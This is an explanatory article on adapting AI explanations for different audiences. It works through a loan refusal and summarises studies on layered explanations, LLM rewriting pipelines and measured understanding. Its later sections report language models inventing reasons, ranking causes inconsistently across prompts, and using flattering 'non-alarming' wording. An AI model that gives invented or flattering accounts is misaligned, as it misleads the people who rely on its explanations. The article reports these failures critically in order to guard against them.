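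- Justification, mainly for developers and users, gives reasons that make sense to a person. Labels show that those parts of the image are features of a gorilla.
- Assurance, mainly for users and ethicists, concerns the system's behaviour in general. Further examples show that it does not mistake people for gorillas.

For the loan, the layers could be the arithmetic that produced the score of 33, the repayment pattern used to set five points for each year in a job, and test results for different groups of applicants. The lender could give a one-sentence answer before these layers.

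The weakness of this design is that many people never open the layers. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a tutoring program that gives students hints and explains each hint in up to six pages. They chose students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thinking. Of the 16 who had to click a button to see the explanation, seven opened it and only three went past the first page. When the first page opened automatically, 14 of 20 students went on to other pages. If a lender waits until the third page to explain how to dispute a loan refusal, many applicants may never see it.

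### One record, several explanations

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* proposes a record that an organisation keeps for as long as it uses a model. The record contains the model's observed inputs and outputs, and a simpler, readable model that must give the same output in every recorded case. If a new case does not fit, software revises the simpler model. Different stakeholders get answers to their questions from the record through "interfaces", which can change it only through the documented update procedure.

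The researchers tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a type of shellfish, into three age groups. Twenty rules, each using at most three inputs, matched the network's output on all 4,177 recorded cases. One interface shows the rule that covers a particular abalone, another shows the nearest rule with a different result, and a third maps which measurements matter for which animals. A farm worker and an auditor could therefore ask different questions and get answers based on the same model.

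Rules that match the network can still be wrong, since the network was only 64% accurate. They describe what the network did in recorded cases and may fail on new ones. The framework assumes the model stays fixed, so a lender that retrained its model would need a new record. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, applies a similar idea to individual claims. Each claim carries its source, assumptions and limitations. The audience matters only at the last step, which selects, orders and words the claims but may not add new ones. For example, "a debt of 5 would have been enough" follows from the loan formula, but "you could reduce your debt to 5" can appear in the letter only if the record contains evidence about the applicant's finances. The framework is conceptual, and following it does not guarantee an accurate or useful explanation.

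### Rewriting for a named reader

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* argues that systems should adapt their explanations in real time to each person's expertise, language, culture and disabilities. One expert interviewed for the paper described people receiving "30 plots slapped down" and becoming "overwhelmed and angry at the AI".

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It works in four steps, the last three of which use language models with separate instructions:

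1. An evidence card records the prediction, the person's data, the SHAP value of each factor and limits on what the text may claim. All three versions use the same card.
2. A "Framer" plans the text for one audience, including the order of the factors, the tone and any warnings.
3. A "Narrator" writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A "Reviewer" compares the draft with the card. It checks that the draft invents nothing, preserves the direction and relative size of each effect, makes no claims about causes, gives no medical advice and suits the reader. It can send the draft back twice.

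In one case, a draft explanation for a patient listed all the main factors as reasons why the model had predicted a stroke, although the entries for hypertension and gender had counted against that prediction. The Reviewer gave the draft 2 out of 5 and returned it to the Narrator.

Musicco and colleagues compared their system with 11 alternatives, using three AI models as judges. The judges ranked it first for patients and clinicians. It came third for data scientists, behind two systems that simply named the audience in a single prompt. The clinician ranking is less certain because the judges often disagreed about those texts.

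The human evaluation was small and did not test what readers had understood. Five people in each audience rated six explanations. Clinicians rated the texts 4.7 out of 5 for understandability and 4.1 for trust, while lay people in the role of patients rated them 4.2 for understandability and 3.0 for trust.

The texts for patients also lost information. They left out all the patient's measurements by design. When another AI model read them, it correctly identified whether each factor raised or lowered the risk about 70% of the time, compared with 99% for patient texts from the single-prompt systems. The Reviewer therefore does not guarantee that a reader can tell. A standard formula put the patient texts at about a twelfth-grade reading level, the last year of US high school, which is high for a general audience.

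The AI judges matched every text to its intended audience, but people may find this harder. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of automated plans for construction and farming tasks. Most participants reported that the adapted versions improved their understanding. But participants correctly identified the versions for non-experts only 37% of the time in the construction task and 23% in the farming task.

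### Does added text improve understanding?

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested AI-written explanations with 128 participants. Each participant saw charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk and faulty circuit boards, once without explanatory text and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text described what the chart showed, how to read it and what it meant in practice.

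Participants rated statements such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. Adding text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most on both measures. However, people who used AI more often in general gained more trust than those who used it less.

Truss and colleagues didn't ask participants any questions with right or wrong answers, and they acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. Besides explaining the charts, the text in the circuit-board scenario reported that such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That result alone could make people trust the model, and this scenario had one of the two largest increases in trust.

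People's sense of how well they understand a system can be a poor guide to how well they actually understand it. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, measured both in 149 people and found almost no correlation (0.01). In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though the arguments had nothing to do with how it had reached it.

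Sometimes the explanations people rate highest also help them perform best. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a US law school admission test with an AI's help. They rated explanations written by a language model highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and also did best with them. They recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. But a team cannot tell from ratings alone whether its highest-rated explanations also lead to the best performance.

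Researchers could test understanding by asking people to predict what the model would do if one input changed, or to find a planted mistake in an explanation. They could test trust by measuring whether explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

### Three versions of one refusal

Suppose the lender's record contains the applicant's figures, the calculations and one test result: the score was wrong for 30% of past borrowers in their first year in a job, compared with 20% of all past borrowers. The data scientist's version could be:

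> The application was refused because it scored 33, below the threshold of 45. The inputs were an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 1 year in the job. Relative to the average applicant's score of 58, the Shapley values were −15 for years in the job, −6 for income and −4 for debt. The error rate is 30% for first-year employees, compared with 20% overall.

The loan officer's version could be:

> The recommendation is to refuse, because the score is 33 and 45 is needed. Having only one year in the job lowered the score most. In tests, 30% of scores were wrong for people this new to a job, compared with 20% overall. The employer's letter is worth checking, and you can overrule the score.

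The applicant's version could be:

> We have refused your loan because you scored 33 and needed 45. We used an income of £40,000, a debt of £20,000 and 1 year in your job. Compared with our average applicant, your short time in the job lowered your score most. With your other figures unchanged, 3.4 years in the job, an income of £60,000 or a debt of £5,000 would have been enough. If a figure is wrong or you disagree, you can reply to this letter and a member of staff will review the decision.

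The table compares the three versions with the record.

| Information | Data scientist | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, threshold and result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main reason | Yes, in points | Yes | Yes |
| Figures used | All three | Years in the job only | All three |
| Error rate for people new in a job | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes that would have been enough | No | No | Yes |
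| How to challenge the score | No | Yes | Yes |

The versions agree on every fact they share, and software could check most of this by comparing the numbers. But the omissions can still harm the applicant, who never learns that the score is less reliable for people like them, which may be their best argument for a review. A lender might leave this out to keep the letter short or to avoid a dispute. One solution is to combine the designs by linking the applicant's letter to the officer's version.

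True statements can also appear to conflict. In its texts for patients, Musicco and colleagues' system moved factors that a person can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places. If a lender did the same, its letter might mention income and debt before time in the job, which the applicant can't speed up. If the loan officer then said that time in the job was the main reason, the applicant could fairly suspect that one account was false. The letter should separate "what lowered your score most" from "what you could change".

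### How fine should the tailoring be?

Nimmo and colleagues found little reason to tailor explanations to individual traits. Participants checked comments that an AI had classified as toxic or not, with the most influential words highlighted. The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. They measured engagement, trust and perceived understanding, and asked 12 questions about how the system worked.

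Only age and openness to new ideas were related to actual understanding. Someone ten years older scored about 0.6 points lower out of 15, and more open people also scored lower, though the researchers warn that their short questionnaire measures openness poorly. They recommend focusing on larger groups that differ more obviously, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. They also doubt that collecting personal details is worthwhile unless people use a system repeatedly, which few loan applicants do.

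Most of these traits did not predict who understood the explanation, but everyone saw the same kind, so the study could not show whether people would have understood a personalised one better. Most participants also had little experience with AI, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

Bahel and colleagues provide evidence for personalisation. Their program opened the first page of each explanation automatically and, if students tried to close it within 27 seconds, asked them to reconsider. Students with this version looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for students without it, and learned more. But all the students had the same two traits, so the study does not show that students with other traits need a different version. An earlier study with the same program suggests they might, because highly conscientious students learned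 less with explanations than with hints alone.

Personalisation can also please people without helping them. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) cites studies in which tailored explanations of recommendations increased satisfaction but made people's decisions less effective. The paper personalises more cautiously, changing only the order of the sentences to suit the reader's history, so nobody loses any facts. Comparing this order with one based on someone else's history tests whether the personal match matters.

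A lender does better to tailor explanations to a person's task than to their personality. The lender can ask applicants whether they want to reapply or dispute the decision, and let anyone see more detail.

### What can go wrong in the rewriting

A language model may invent reasons. It could turn "a short time in the job lowered your score by 15 points" into "people who change jobs are unreliable", which the formula does not show. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models invented far less about an AI agent's behaviour when they were given the path of decisions behind its action. When they were given information about the agent's situation without that path, they sometimes invented more than when they were given no information about its behaviour. How much the models invented was not significantly related to how accurately they predicted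 the agent's actions. A lender therefore can't assume that an explanation is free of invention because the model that wrote it predicts the score correctly.

Explanations for different audiences may contradict each other if a model works out the reasons afresh for each one. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask language models whether two database records described the same thing and why. Even ChatGPT-5, which was more consistent, ranked the reasons differently for different prompts. The average agreement between its rankings was 0.6, where 1 means an identical order, so about one pair of reasons in five switched places. A fixed evidence card reduces this risk because the lender calculates the reasons once and the model only rewords them.

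The least expert readers are the most vulnerable to a flattering explanation. Musicco and colleagues' Framer is designed to use "non-alarming" wording for patients, which is kind if the risk is small but could reassure someone who ought to worry. These readers are also the least able to check what they are told, and Ehsan and colleagues' robot experiment showed that people may be impressed by output they do not understand.

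Leaving out the figures makes this worse. If a clinic has recorded a patient's weight incorrectly, the patient cannot spot the mistake in a version that mentions body mass index without giving its value.
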